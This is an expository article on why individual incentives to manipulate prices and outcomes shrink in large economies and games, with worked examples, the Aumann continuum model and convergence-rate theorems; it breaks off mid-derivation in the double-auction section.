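# Vanishing individual manipulation incentives in large economies and large games

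## What manipulation is and why numbers matter

In economics and game theory, a participant in a market or game manipulates when she acts untruthfully, or does not act as a price taker, in order to change prices, outcomes or others' behaviour in her favour. For example, a farmer may hold back part of the harvest to keep the price up, or a bidder may understate what an item is worth to him. Whether manipulation pays depends a good deal on how many others take part. A wheat farmer can raise the price noticeably by selling less if she is one of two in a valley, but not if she is one of ten thousand.

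Economists have long used that observation to justify models in which nobody manipulates at all. Augustin Cournot published the classic model of the small-numbers case in 1838, in which a few firms each choose an output and together determine the price. General theorems about what one participant can gain by manipulating a large economy came much later. Postlewaite and Roberts (1976), in *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies*, proved that a consumer can generally gain by misreporting her demand, but that the most she can gain goes to zero as the economy grows, provided that it grows in certain ways. Later theorems cover auctions, rules for allocating goods without money, and games that have no prices.

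### Games, equilibrium and price taking

A game has players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each player, which is a number that depends on everybody's actions. A player may also have private information, called the player's type, such as a seller's cost or a bidder's valuation.

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can raise her own payoff by changing her action while the others keep theirs. An epsilon-Nash equilibrium is looser, in that no player can gain more than epsilon by such a change. Epsilon is measured in the same units as the payoffs, so whether it is small depends on how large they are. For example, a gain of 1 is trivial for a firm that earns a million but large for one that earns 2.

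*Strong Convergence to the Mean-Field Limit of A Finite Agent Equilibrium* (2020) defines a price taker as an agent who behaves as if her own trading has no impact on the price. People do this without thinking about it. For example, a trader who values options with the Black–Scholes model acts as a price taker, because the model treats the share price as a random process unaffected by her own orders.

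A price taker chooses her best output given a fixed price. A player in a Nash equilibrium chooses her best output given the fixed actions of the others, taking into account that her own output moves the price. In a finite market these choices usually differ, and the difference between them is the scope for manipulation.

### Misreporting and moving the market

A mechanism is a rule that turns participants' reports into an outcome. One way to manipulate it is to report something false. The Walrasian mechanism collects reported demands and sets prices at which reported demand equals supply. *On the Efficiency of the Walrasian Mechanism* (2013) gives the example of the New York Stock Exchange, which computes its opening price this way.

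*The Rate of Convergence to Efficiency in the Buyer's Bid Double Auction* (Satterthwaite and Williams, 1989) analyses an auction that shows where the temptation to misreport comes from. There are m sellers with one item each and m buyers who each want one. Each seller submits an offer and each buyer a bid, all at the same time. The auctioneer ranks the 2m numbers from lowest to highest and takes number m + 1 as the price. Sellers who asked for less than the price sell, and buyers who bid at least the price buy. A seller trades only when her offer is strictly below the price, so her offer never sets the price she receives, and she can do no better than state her true value. A buyer's bid may turn out to be number m + 1, in which case a slightly lower bid would reduce the price he pays, but bidding lower also risks losing the item. When all values are equally likely to fall anywhere between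 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which each buyer bids m/(m + 1) of his true value, which is two thirds with two buyers and ten elevenths with ten.

The other kind of manipulation works through actions rather than reports. A firm in Cournot's model can raise the price by producing less. Outside markets, a player may move early in the hope that others will copy her, or choose her current action to influence what others do later.

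In *Strategyproofness for “Price Takers” as a Desideratum for Market Design*, Azevedo and Budish distinguish manipulations that vanish as the market grows from those that persist at any size. For instance, if winners pay what they bid, a bidder gains by bidding below his value no matter how many rivals he has, because his bid is the price he pays.

### A market with n sellers

A small model makes the effect of numbers exact. Take n identical sellers of one good. Seller i chooses an output q_i, and Q is the total. The price is 1 − Q/n, so it depends on average output. Demand grows in step with the number of sellers, as if each new seller arrived with her own batch of customers. Producing q_i costs q_i²/2, which means that every further unit costs more than the one before. Seller i therefore earns

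q_i(1 − Q/n) − q_i²/2.

Suppose first that everyone takes the price as given. At a fixed price p, a seller who produces q earns pq − q²/2. The derivative, p − q, is zero at q = p, so she sells a quantity equal to the price. If all sellers do this, average output is p, and the price equation becomes p = 1 − p. The price is therefore 1/2, and each seller sells 1/2 and earns 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8.

Now let one seller work out what her own output does to the price, while the other n − 1 go on selling 1/2 each. If she sells q, the price is (n + 1)/(2n) − q/n, and her profit is

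q(n + 1)/(2n) − q²/n − q²/2.

The derivative is zero where (n + 1)/(2n) = q(n + 2)/n. Her best output is therefore

q = (n + 1)/(2(n + 2)),

which falls short of the price-taking output by 1/(2(n + 2)). Her profit there is (n + 1)²/(8n(n + 2)). Since (n + 1)² is n(n + 2) + 1, this exceeds 1/8 by exactly

1/(8n(n + 2)).

As a share of the 1/8 she earned before, the gain is 1/(n(n + 2)).

| Sellers (n) | Best output for the lone deviator | Price after she deviates | Gain in profit | Gain as a share of profit |
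|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.5625 | 0.0156 | 12.5% |
| 10 | 0.458 | 0.5042 | 0.00104 | 0.83% |
| 100 | 0.495 | 0.50005 | 0.0000123 | about 0.01% |

Price taking by everyone is an epsilon-Nash equilibrium of this market with epsilon equal to 1/(8n(n + 2)), but it is never an exact Nash equilibrium. In the exact equilibrium, each seller produces n/(2n + 1), which is 0.4 with two sellers and 0.4975 with a hundred.

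The gain falls much faster than the power to move the price. Withholding a unit raises the price by 1/n, so price impact halves when the number of sellers doubles. The gain drops to roughly a quarter. To see why, let the seller cut her output from 1/2 to 1/2 − d. Her profit changes by

d/(2n) − d²(1/2 + 1/n).

The term d/(2n) is the benefit, a price rise of d/n on the half unit she used to sell. The term in d² is the cost. It is negligible at first, because the last bit of output she sold as a price-taker only just covered its production cost. The output before it was more profitable, so each further cut loses her more. Since the benefit is only 1/(2n) per unit withheld, she stops when d reaches about 1/(2n). She therefore withholds an amount of order 1/n and gains an amount of order 1/n per unit, so her total gain is of order 1/n².

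The same market can also run on reports, with each seller giving an operator a supply schedule that lists how much she would sell at each price. The operator then finds the price at which supply meets demand. The truthful schedule is q = p. A seller who understates it pushes the price up, but the other sellers supply more at the higher price, which undoes part of the rise. Her best report is 1 − 1/(2n) times the truthful schedule, and it gains her 1/(8(4n² − 1)), which is 6.7% of profit with two sellers and 0.25% with ten. Lying to the operator pays less than withholding a fixed quantity when rivals do not react, but both gains shrink at the same 1/n² rate.

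A similar pair of rates appears in models with private information. *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information* (Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams, 1994) studies a market with m buyers and m sellers, all of whom shade their reports. It shows that in any equilibrium a trader misreports by an amount of order 1/m at most, and that the resulting loss of gains from trade is of order 1/m². This is a loss to the whole market, while the 1/n² in the n-seller market is one manipulator's gain, but in both cases a small distortion near an optimum has an effect of the order of its square.

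### When a game counts as large

The incentive to manipulate shrinks in the n-seller market because of the way n enters the payoffs. Adding players is not enough by itself. Gradwohl and Kalai (2021) point out in *Large Games* that one can always add dummy players to a small game. If 98 people whose choices affect nobody's payoff join the two-seller market, the game has a hundred players, but a seller who withholds output still gains 12.5%.

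Game theorists have two ways of ruling such cases out. One is to restrict what a payoff may depend on. *Large Robust Games* (Kalai, 2002) introduced the term "semi-anonymous" for games in which a player's payoff depends only on her own type and action and on the empirical distribution of the others' types and actions. The empirical distribution is the share of those players with each combination of type and action, such as the share who are low-cost sellers and sell a lot. If two of her opponents swapped both type and action, her payoff would therefore stay the same.

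Anonymity is less restrictive than it sounds. It still allows a seller to care differently about what buyers do and what rival sellers do, because Kalai makes each player's role part of their type, so "buyer" and "seller" are categories within the distribution. Types can also include location or profession, as long as the number of types stays finite. However, a game on a social network, where each person cares only about her own neighbours, does violate the condition.

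The other restriction limits how much one player can affect another's payoff. *Lipschitz Games* (Azrieli and Shmaya, 2011) defines the Lipschitz constant of a game as the largest change in any player's payoff that a single opponent can cause by switching strategy. This is also commonly called strategic sensitivity. If outputs in the n-seller market lie between 0 and 1, the strategic sensitivity is 1/n, because a rival who goes from selling nothing to selling 1 lowers the price by 1/n and so costs another seller at most 1/n.

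In Gradwohl and Kalai's pandemic example, each of n people either stays at home, for a fixed payoff h, or goes out, for a payoff of 1 − p, where p is the fraction of the others who are out. One person's choice changes p by 1/(n − 1), so the sensitivity is 1/(n − 1). If the payoff from going out is not linear in p but never changes faster than some fixed rate M, the sensitivity is at most M/(n − 1) and still shrinks to zero as n grows. But if someone has a threshold at which one more person outdoors changes her payoff by 1/4, the sensitivity is at least 1/4 however large n is.

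A game can have semi-anonymity or low sensitivity without the other. The social-network game is not anonymous, but its sensitivity is low if everyone has many neighbours. Kalai describes a game with the opposite combination. Each player chooses one of two computers. Player 1 is an expert, who gets a payoff of 1 for choosing the machine he prefers. Every other player gets 1 for matching the expert's choice and 0 otherwise. The game fits the semi-anonymous form if "expert" is treated as a type. Yet when the expert switches, every other player's payoff can go from 1 to 0, no matter how many players there are.

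### Small effect, small gain, small deviation

Discussions of large markets often fail to distinguish three claims about an individual: her effect on others is small, her gain from manipulation is small, and her best action is close to the truthful or price-taking one. All three are true in the n-seller market. In other settings, one can be true while another is false, so proving one does not prove the others.

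A small effect on prices limits what a seller can gain by manipulating them. At the old price, no output beats the price-taking output, so any gain from deviating must come from the change in price and cannot exceed that change times the quantity she sells. If her price impact is of order 1/n, so is this bound, without any assumption about rising costs. The argument does require her effect on prices to be small, which a large number of traders does not guarantee. The theorem of Postlewaite and Roberts covers economies that grow by replication, where each trader is copied repeatedly, and otherwise requires that equilibrium prices vary continuously with the economy near the limit. Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2021), in *Information, market power, and price volatility*, show that when traders submit demand schedules, some forms of private information allow market power to be arbitrarily large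 whatever the number of traders. Jackson and Manelli (1994), in *Approximate Competitive Equilibria in Large Economies*, obtain nearly competitive outcomes in large economies only by restricting what agents believe about one another's actions.

The converse is false. Kalai's expert affects the other players as much as the game allows, but he has nothing to gain from using that influence because his own payoff depends only on whether he gets the computer he likes.

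"Small effect" also needs a qualifier, because a small effect on each of many people can add up. When one seller in the n-seller market withholds the amount that is best for her, the price rises. Each of the other sellers, who withhold nothing, gains 1/(4n(n + 2)), twice what she gains. With a hundred sellers, the others together gain 198 times as much as she does.

The step from a small gain to a small deviation is the weakest of all. Osborne's *The theory of the firm and industry equilibrium* uses the example of a market where every unit costs 30 to make and the price is 120 − Q, where Q is total output. Under perfect competition the price is 30 and the firms sell 90 units in all, or 90/n each if they share the market equally. By Osborne's formula, a firm's best output is half of what the others leave of those 90 units, so a firm that deviates alone from the competitive outcome sells 45/n.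 It cuts its output in half however many firms there are, even though its gain, 2025/n², shrinks as n grows.

Each firm in this market shrinks as n grows, but a lone deviator still halves its output if demand grows with the number of firms. With a price of 120 − Q/n, a competitive firm sells 90 units at every n, while a lone deviator sells 45 and gains 2025/n. Because unit cost is constant, a firm at the competitive price earns no profit on any unit. It therefore loses nothing by dropping half of them, and even a tiny rise in price makes the cut worthwhile. In the n-seller market, rising costs bring the seller's choice back towards 1/2 and make her gain fall as 1/n² instead of 1/n.

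Knowing that players can gain at most a small epsilon by changing course is not enough to predict their behavior, because they may have little reason to leave whatever course they are on. *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (Radner, 1980) studies a Cournot market that is repeated a finite number of times, with firms that are content to come close to their best response. If the industry lasts long relative to the number of firms, there are epsilon-equilibria in which a cartel survives for any given length of time. If there are many firms relative to the industry's lifetime, every epsilon-equilibrium is close to the competitive one.

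A small deviation can produce a large gain. In an auction for a single painting, raising a bid by one cent can change who wins.

All three claims concern a single agent who deviates while all others keep their behavior fixed. They do not limit what sellers can gain by acting together. In a market of any size, if all n sellers agreed to sell 1/3 each, each would earn 1/6, a third more than price takers earn. The claims also do not cover the case where the other sellers are learning agents, who revise their outputs in response to what they see.

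## Economies with a continuum of traders

In the n-seller market, price taking by everyone is an epsilon-Nash equilibrium at every n, but epsilon never reaches zero. Robert Aumann, a mathematician and game theorist, saw a contradiction in models of this kind. Perfect competition means that no single participant affects the market, yet economists had always studied it with finitely many traders, whose individual influence can be small but never mathematically negligible. In *Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, Aumann (1964) therefore proposed a market with as many traders as there are points on a line.

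### Traders as points on a line

Aumann's traders are the points of the interval from 0 to 1. The numbers only serve as names, so traders 0.30 and 0.31 need have nothing in common. Trader t starts with a bundle of goods i(t), such as some apples and some bread, and ends with a bundle x(t). In a finite market one would add up the bundles to check that traders end with as much of each good as they started with. Here one integrates, and x is an allocation if

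∫x(t) dt = ∫i(t) dt.

The size of a group of traders is its length. The traders between 1/4 and 1/2 make up a quarter of the market. A single trader has length zero, and so does a group of a billion traders. Total demand is the integral of individual demand, and changing a function at one point does not change its integral, so total demand stays the same when one trader doubles her purchases.

In a continuum version of the n-seller market, the price is 1 minus the integral of all outputs. If the others each sell 1/2, the price is 1/2 whatever one seller does. A seller who sells q earns q/2 − q²/2, which is highest at q = 1/2. Price taking is now an exact Nash equilibrium, and a seller gains nothing by withholding output.

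This works only if the market has no "atoms", Aumann's condition for ensuring that no individual has influence. HET Website's *The Continuum Economy* illustrates the term with a Mr. Atom, who alone occupies the interval from 1/4 to 1/2. The economy still has infinitely many traders, but his departure would remove a quarter of it. Aumann conceded that his model does not fit a market with a participant like General Motors. For other markets he defended it as an approximation, comparing it to fluid mechanics, where physicists treat a liquid as continuous although it consists of finitely many molecules.

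### The core and competitive allocations

Aumann's theorem connects two descriptions of where trade might end up. The first is a competitive allocation, in which each good has a price such that almost every trader (all except a set of length zero) has the best bundle she can buy with the value of her initial goods. The second is the core, which is defined without prices as the set of allocations that no group of positive length can block. A group can block an allocation if its members could divide their own initial goods among themselves in a way that each of them prefers.

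In a finite market, every competitive allocation is in the core, but the core usually contains others. Two people who swap apples for bread can typically agree on a range of bargains that neither could block, and only a few of those correspond to a competitive price. Aumann proved that with a continuum of traders, the core and the set of competitive allocations are the same. He assumed that every good is present in the market, that traders always want more of each good, and that their preferences are continuous. Gérard Debreu and Herbert Scarf had earlier proved that the core shrinks towards the competitive allocations as a finite market grows, but they needed a fixed number of types with many identical traders in each, whereas Aumann allowed all traders to differ.

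The half of the proof showing that no group can block a competitive allocation also works in finite markets. If a group could block one, each member would receive a bundle she prefers to her current one. At market prices, that bundle must cost more than her initial goods, or she would have bought it already. The new bundles would therefore cost more in total than the group's initial goods, which is impossible because the group can only redistribute those same goods.

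The converse, that every core allocation is competitive, needs the continuum. At a given allocation, some traders might gladly give a loaf for three apples, and others might gladly give one apple for a third of a loaf. Three traders of the second kind then balance one of the first. In a continuum one can always assemble groups in exactly the right proportions, because for almost every trader, the others willing to make nearly the same trade fill some positive length, and one can take a piece of any smaller length. Together these groups would block the allocation, so at a core allocation no combination of trades that make the traders better off can cancel out in this way. It follows geometrically that there are prices at which, in every such trade, the goods received cost more than the goods given up, which makes the allocation competitive.

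The theorem leaves open whether a competitive allocation exists. Aumann (1966), in *Existence of Competitive Equilibria in Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, proved that one does even if traders dislike mixtures, like someone who wants a house in either of two towns but not half of each. In a finite market, the demand of such traders jumps at certain prices, so there may be no price at which the market clears. With a continuum, the share of traders who choose each town at those prices can take any value, so total demand can match supply.

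### Games with a continuum of players

David Schmeidler extended the approach to games in general. In a small game, players may have to randomise to reach an equilibrium. Suppose Ann wants to wear the same colour as Bob, but Bob wants to wear a different colour from Ann. Whether they choose red or blue, one of them would rather switch, so in equilibrium both must choose at random. Now suppose half of the interval takes Ann's place and the other half takes Bob's, and every player cares about the share of the other group that wears her colour. If half of each group wears red and the other half blue, nobody gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium in which no player randomises.

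Schmeidler (1973), in *Equilibrium points of nonatomic games*, proved that a pure-strategy equilibrium of this kind exists when each player has a finite number of actions and her payoff depends only on her own action and on the share of players, overall or within given groups, who take each action. These shares play the role of prices in a market. No player can change them, so each chooses her best action given the shares. If the game were repeated, others could not detect a lone deviation from the shares and punish it.

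Khan et al. (1997), in *On the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria in Games with a Continuum*, gave counterexamples showing that the existence result's limits on the number of actions cannot be relaxed. *Equilibria of nonatomic anonymous games* (2020) takes up an objection by Lloyd Shapley to a different requirement. To integrate over players, Schmeidler needed their choices to form a "measurable" function, one regular enough to have an integral. Shapley objected that this ties together choices that players are supposed to make independently. The 2020 paper drops the requirement and shows that an epsilon-equilibrium still exists, though an exact equilibrium may not.

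### Why truthful reports are optimal

The core theorem covers groups that leave the market but not lying by individuals, which Peter Hammond analysed in *Straightforward Individual Incentive Compatibility in Large Economies* (1979).

Suppose every trader reports her preferences to the operator of a Walrasian mechanism. The operator needs only the distribution of reports to find the prices that clear the market. Each trader then receives the best trade, according to her report, among those in which her purchases cost no more than her sales bring in.

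If one trader reports false preferences, the distribution of reports does not change, because she has length zero. The prices depend only on that distribution, so they do not change either, and neither do the trades she can afford. Her report only affects which of those trades she gets, and she gets the one that is best according to the preferences she reports, so she cannot do better than tell the truth. This holds whatever the others report, so the mechanism is strategy-proof.

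In the n-seller market, a seller gains by slightly understating her supply schedule. In the continuum market, the price stays at 1/2, so a seller who reports half her true schedule sells 1/4 instead of 1/2, and her profit falls from 1/8 to 3/32.

Hammond, in *Abstracts of Articles and Research Papers*, calls this property of competitive markets "intuitively obvious and generally known". His 1979 paper showed that a mechanism has the property exactly when it amounts to letting each trader choose from a menu that does not depend on her own characteristics. A set of affordable trades is such a menu, and so is an income tax schedule that applies to everyone. An auction in which winners pay their bids lacks the property even in a continuum, because each bidder's own bid sets his price. Hammond also gave conditions under which the competitive mechanism, without lump-sum transfers, is the only satisfactory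 one by the standard of Pareto efficiency, meaning that nobody could be made better off without making somebody else worse off.

A continuum of traders can make truth-telling an equilibrium for an artificial reason. Roger Guesnerie pointed out that if preferences vary smoothly along the continuum, an operator could infer a trader's preferences from her neighbours' reports, then ignore her own report or punish her if it differs. *Multilaterally Strategy-Proof Mechanisms in Random Aumann–Hildenbrand Macroeconomies* (Hammond, 1998) avoids this by drawing each trader's characteristics independently at random, so the operator can learn nothing about her from her neighbours' reports.

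The same paper considers traders who also deal with one another outside the mechanism. If a mechanism sells bread more cheaply to some people than to others, two traders can profit by reselling it, even though together they have length zero and cannot affect the mechanism's prices. Hammond gives conditions under which a mechanism immune to such deals must offer everyone the same prices for goods they can resell.

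### Exact strategy-proofness in finite markets

*Strategy-Proof Exchange* (Barberà and Jackson, 1995) shows that, under some fairly natural conditions, exactly strategy-proof mechanisms for finite markets cannot come ever closer to the Walrasian one as the market grows, even if the continuum approximates a large finite market. The conditions are that nobody ends up worse off than if she had not traded, that what traders receive does not depend on their names, and that the goods handed out equal the goods brought in. The mechanism must also be "non-bossy", which means that a trader cannot change what others get without changing what she gets herself.

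The only strategy-proof rules that satisfy these conditions have traders exchange goods in proportions set in advance. The simplest such rule for two goods might fix a rate of two apples per loaf. Traders state how much they want to trade at that rate, and if too many want to sell bread, the rule rations the sellers. No report affects the rate, so nobody can improve it by lying, but it also cannot respond to scarcity. After a bad apple harvest, the rate would still be two apples per loaf, and many people with bread to sell would find few apples on offer.

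A rule can use more proportions as the number of traders grows, but this does not make it efficient in the limit. Córdoba and Hammond (1998) explain in *Asymptotically Strategy-Proof Walrasian Exchange* that the number of permitted lines of trade grows at most in proportion to the number of traders, but so does the number of dimensions in which allocations can vary. The lines therefore still miss almost all efficient allocations. Tierney (2021), in *Simple Social Choice Rules for Exchange*, derives a similar class of rules from different conditions, including a limit on how much information traders have to send. The result therefore does not seem to depend on Barberà and Jackson's particular list of conditions.

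An efficient mechanism for the continuum is therefore not the limit of exactly strategy-proof finite mechanisms that meet those conditions, but it can be the limit of slightly manipulable mechanisms. The finite Walrasian mechanism is the obvious candidate, since the gain from misreporting shrinks to zero as the economy grows, under the conditions of Postlewaite and Roberts. For a real market, the continuum result is thus evidence only that traders gain little by lying.

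Córdoba and Hammond tried to keep more of the exact result by giving up two of the conditions, anonymity and non-bossiness. They set one trader apart as a "balancing agent" and divide the rest into two roughly equal groups. Each group's reports determine the other group's prices, so no one can influence her own prices. This makes the rule bossy, since a trader can change the other group's prices without changing her own trade. Because the two groups face slightly different prices, purchases and sales no longer match exactly, and the balancing agent takes up the difference.

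The balancing agent might lose heavily from absorbing the imbalance between the groups, so the mechanism charges every other trader a transaction fee. With n traders, chance differences between the groups would typically leave an imbalance of order √n. Because the fees are spread over n people, they can cover this imbalance and still become negligible per person as the economy grows. The outcome then approaches the Walrasian one for everybody except the balancing agent.

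This construction works only with high probability. When traders' characteristics are independent random draws, the probability that truthful reporting is a Nash equilibrium tends to 1 as the number of traders grows, for nearly all economies in the class that Córdoba and Hammond study. This is weaker than full strategy-proofness, under which truth is optimal whatever the others report. Córdoba and Hammond conjecture that, if traders may have any of the usual kinds of preferences, no mechanism can be strategy-proof, balanced and approximately Walrasian in large markets while leaving nobody worse off than without trade.

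### Traders of weight zero who could still affect prices

The proof that truth is optimal relies on one report leaving the distribution unchanged. It does not show that a slight change in the distribution would barely move prices. Louis Makowski and Joseph Ostroy made this distinction central to their work on perfect competition. In their view, competition is perfect if individuals cannot affect prices, and giving each of them weight zero does not by itself guarantee that. One has to check whether a very small group's effect on prices vanishes as the group shrinks to a single trader.

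Suppose half of a continuum of traders own left gloves, the other half own equally many right gloves, and everyone values a pair at $10 and a single glove at nothing. Any two prices that add up to $10 clear the market. But if a fraction of the left gloves disappears, however small, right gloves are in surplus, so their price falls to zero and a left glove costs $10.

In a finite version, n people own three left gloves each, and n people own three right gloves each, except for one who owns two. There is one more left glove than right, so left gloves sell for nothing. If an owner of left gloves hides two of his three, there is one more right glove than left, and he sells his remaining glove for $10. His gain is $10 however many traders there are.

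Such cases require an almost exact balance. With three or more surplus left gloves, no single owner could remove the surplus and still have a glove to sell. Postlewaite and Roberts require prices to vary continuously near the limit, which also excludes this market.

A trader with weight zero can also have market power when there are as many goods as traders. Aumann's model has a finite number of goods, so most goods can have a great many suppliers. But in a continuum of painters who each sell only their own pictures, every painter has weight zero and still sets the price of her work.

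Private information can also give a trader disproportionate influence. A trader with a negligible amount of wheat might be the only person who knows that the harvest has failed, and her report could then change the price for everyone. *Perfect Competition in Differential Information Economies* (2006) therefore separately assumes that each person's private information affects only a negligible group of others. Under this assumption, it shows that some allocations are both competitive and immune to misreporting, and that the same holds approximately in large finite economies.

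## Finite markets that grow: the Roberts–Postlewaite theorem and rates of convergence

In 1972 the economist Leonid Hurwicz observed that traders in a finite Walrasian market can gain by misreporting their demand, because their reports help to determine the price. Watt (2022), in *Strong Monotonicity and Perturbation-Proofness of Exchange Economies*, cites a 1979 theorem by Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont that no mechanism for traders who value goods in money is strategy-proof, efficient and budget-balanced. A finite market therefore involves either some manipulation or some waste. The extent of manipulation depends on how much a trader can gain from it, and a 1976 theorem gave a general answer for large markets.

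### The theorem of 1976

Postlewaite and Roberts study an exchange economy in which each trader reports an excess demand function to a Walrasian mechanism. The function lists how much of each good she wants to buy at every possible set of prices, with sales counted as negative purchases. A trader's gain from the best possible lie goes to zero as the number of traders grows, if the economy grows by replication or if the growing economies converge to one at which the equilibrium price correspondence is continuous.

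The k-fold replica of an economy has k traders for each original one, with the same preferences and initial goods. If the original has one baker and two farmers, the tenfold replica has ten bakers and twenty farmers.

The equilibrium price correspondence assigns to each economy the set of prices that clear its market. It is a correspondence rather than a function because a market can have several clearing prices. It treats an economy as a distribution of excess demand functions, so that economies of different sizes can be compared. Continuity at the limit economy means that an economy close to the limit has almost the same set of clearing prices, in the sense that every clearing price of either economy is close to one of the other's.

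Here is a sketch of the proof for one trader, Ann, in a market of n traders. Her lie alters only 1/n of the distribution, so as n grows, the economy with her lie and the true economy approach the same limit. By continuity, when n is large, any price she can bring about is close to a clearing price of the limit, which is close to a price that would have cleared the market had she been honest. Whatever she reports, the operator gives her only trades in which her purchases cost no more than her sales bring in, so she does no better than an honest price taker would at the manipulated price. Since that price is close to one that her honesty could have produced, and a small change in price makes little difference to a price taker, Ann gains little by lying.

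The argument compares Ann's outcome with one that honest reports could also have produced. If the market has several clearing prices far apart, she might still profit by misreporting to make the operator choose a different one, so it matters how the operator chooses among them.

Replication makes part of the continuity condition unnecessary. Copying everyone k times multiplies demand and supply by k, so the true economy has the same clearing prices at every size and in the limit. It remains only to show that a single false report cannot create a clearing price far from these. In a large replica it cannot, provided demand varies continuously with prices, because the report's weight in total demand approaches zero as k grows.

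The theorem limits what one trader can gain by misreporting, but Satterthwaite and Williams note that it does not describe an equilibrium in which everyone reports strategically, treat preferences as private information, or give a rate of convergence. Without a rate, a designer who expects fifty traders cannot tell whether that is enough to make the gain small.

Two later results concern the reports themselves. According to Watt, Jackson (1992), *Incentive compatibility and competitive allocations*, proved that under the same continuity condition a trader's best report approaches her true preferences. The example of the firms with constant unit cost shows that a vanishing gain does not guarantee this. Jackson and Manelli (1997), *Approximately competitive equilibria in large finite economies*, allows all consumers to misreport at once. Each may report any demand function that does at least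 as well as the truth in some situation she finds plausible. The paper gives conditions under which all the prices and allocations that clear the reported economy still approach the competitive ones.

Leif Johansen (1977), in *Price-Taking Behavior*, objects to treating any such theorem as the justification of price taking. He argues that the approaches complement one another, since a system of price takers is viable only if it withstands every feasible kind of deviation, and he proposes a taxonomy to track which kinds have been examined. Aumann's core theorem concerns groups that leave the market to trade among themselves, and Postlewaite and Roberts consider one trader who stays and lies, but neither covers sellers who stay and agree to restrict their output.

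### A buyer who can move the price at any size

Watt constructs a market in which the continuity condition fails. The market has N buyers and N units of a single good. N − 1 of the buyers want one unit each and are willing to pay up to 1 for it. The last buyer, Beth, demands 2 − p units at price p.

If everybody is honest, the price is 1. At that price Beth wants exactly one unit, and the others are just willing to take the remaining N − 1. At any lower price, demand would exceed supply. Now suppose Beth claims to want a single unit and to value it at a tiny amount ε. The N buyers then report wanting one unit each, and there are N units to sell. They will all buy only if the price is ε or less, so the price falls from 1 to almost zero. Beth still gets her unit, which is worth 1.5 to her (her true demand implies that the first sliver is worth 2 and the last one 1), so her surplus rises from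 0.5 to nearly 1.5.

Beth's false claim works however large the market is. It lowers the price for all N buyers, so she gains 1 while the seller's revenue falls from N to nearly zero.

Beth has this power because nobody else reacts to the price. The other buyers want N − 1 units in total whether the price is 0.9 or 0.1, so no extra demand stops the price from falling. In the limit economy, where each buyer has one unit of supply and a value of 1, every price from 0 to 1 clears the market. But the true economy clears only at 1, whatever its size.

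As with the gloves, the numbers have to match closely. If there were only N − 1 units, the other buyers would take them all at any price below 1, and Beth could not get a unit cheaply. If there were N + 1, the price would be zero even with honest reports. Supply must lie between these two figures, a range that shrinks relative to the total as N grows.

Postlewaite and Roberts's theorem implies that replication cures the problem, and the cure can be computed. Take k copies of the whole market, so that there are k buyers like Beth, k(N − 1) buyers with unit demand, and kN units. Suppose Beth manipulates her report so that she ends up with 1 − d units. The other k − 1 buyers of her kind have to absorb the missing d, which they do only if the price falls, by d/(k − 1). Beth pays a little less for each unit, but she gives up d units that were worth more to her than their price. Her net gain is

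d(1 − d)/(k − 1) − d²/2,

which is largest at d = 1/(k + 1), where it equals

1/(2(k² − 1)).

She gains one sixth with two copies, about 0.005 with ten and about 0.00005 with a hundred. The number N has dropped out altogether. Adding a million buyers with unit demand does nothing to restrain Beth, whereas adding a single buyer whose demand slopes cuts her gain from nearly 1 to at most a small fraction of that. (With the supply adjusted to match, that is the step from one copy to two.)

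### Strong monotonicity and the 1/N rate

The continuity condition is awkward to verify, because it concerns equilibrium prices and not the preferences that produce them. Watt replaces it with a condition on demand. Demand is strongly monotone if there is a number m > 0 such that, for any two prices p and p′ at which the buyer is active, with demands d and d′,

(d′ − d) · (p − p′) ≥ m‖p − p′‖².

With one good, this means that whenever the price falls by some amount, demand rises by at least m times that amount. The ordinary law of demand is the same inequality with zero on the right-hand side. The unit-demand buyers in the example satisfy that law but not the stronger condition.

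The rate follows from a short calculation. Suppose a buyer lies about her demand and ends up with five fewer loaves than if she had been honest. The other buyers must then absorb five more loaves. If there are a thousand of them, and each buys at least one more loaf for every dollar the price falls, they will absorb all five if the price falls by half a cent. In general, suppose a buyer can change her own purchases by at most c, and the N other buyers have strongly monotone demand, so that each buys at least m more units for every unit the price falls. Then she can move the price by at most c/(mN). Her gain is at most the price change times the quantity she buys, so it is also at most of order 1/N.

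As in the n-seller market, the true gain can be much smaller than this upper bound. In the replicated market, Beth's power over the price shrinks like 1/k and her gain like 1/k². Watt also proves a converse for replicated economies. One trader's power over prices falls at the 1/N rate for every possible level of supply only if the original economy's total demand is strongly monotone.

Demand only needs to be strongly monotone on average. Hardly anybody's demand for houses or cars meets the condition individually, since a person who wants one car does not buy slightly more when the price falls slightly. Suppose N buyers each want one unit, their values are drawn at random between 0 and 1, and there are fewer units than buyers. A buyer who changes her stated value can only move the price between two neighbouring values among the other buyers. The other N − 1 values divide the interval into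 N gaps with an average length of 1/N, so on average she can move the price by about 1/N.

Watt extends this to several goods and general preferences, provided that buyers' preferences are drawn independently from a distribution whose average demand is strongly monotone. The gain from lying is then of order 1/N^(1−ε) for any ε > 0, with probability tending to 1 as the market grows. Azevedo and Budish's theorem for envy-free mechanisms gives a slower rate, close to 1/√N, but applies to many more mechanisms.

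For goods that come in whole units, the condition requires buyers to vary enough that, for any two prices, the probability that a random buyer's demand differs between them is at least proportional to the distance between the prices. Watt verifies this for buyers of two goods who value the pair at more than the sum of the goods' separate values, a case for which no such rate was known. Beth's market fails the condition because all the other buyers have the same value, so none of them would change their demand between a price of 0.2 and one of 0.8. Differences in taste limit manipulation because they ensure that at almost any price some buyer is close to indifferent.

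### Double auctions

These results concern one liar among honest traders. In the double auction with m buyers and m sellers, Satterthwaite and Williams allow all buyers to shade their bids at once, each knowing only his own value and the distributions of the others' values. (Sellers have no reason to misreport in this auction.)

A simplified version of the calculation shows where the rate comes from. Consider a buyer who values the item at v, expects everybody else to be honest, and wonders whether to raise his bid b slightly. A higher bid might overtake the rival bid or offer that stands between him and the item, in which case he gains v − b. It might also just raise the price he pays, which happens if his own bid is the one that sets it. Let g be the probability density of the critical rival figure at b, and M the probability that his own bid sets the price. At the best bid, the benefit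 and the cost of going higher are equal:

(v − b)g = M.

If all values come from one distribution F with density f, the ratio of M to g works out to F(b)/(m f(b)). The buyer therefore shades his bid by

v − b = F(b)/(m f(b)).

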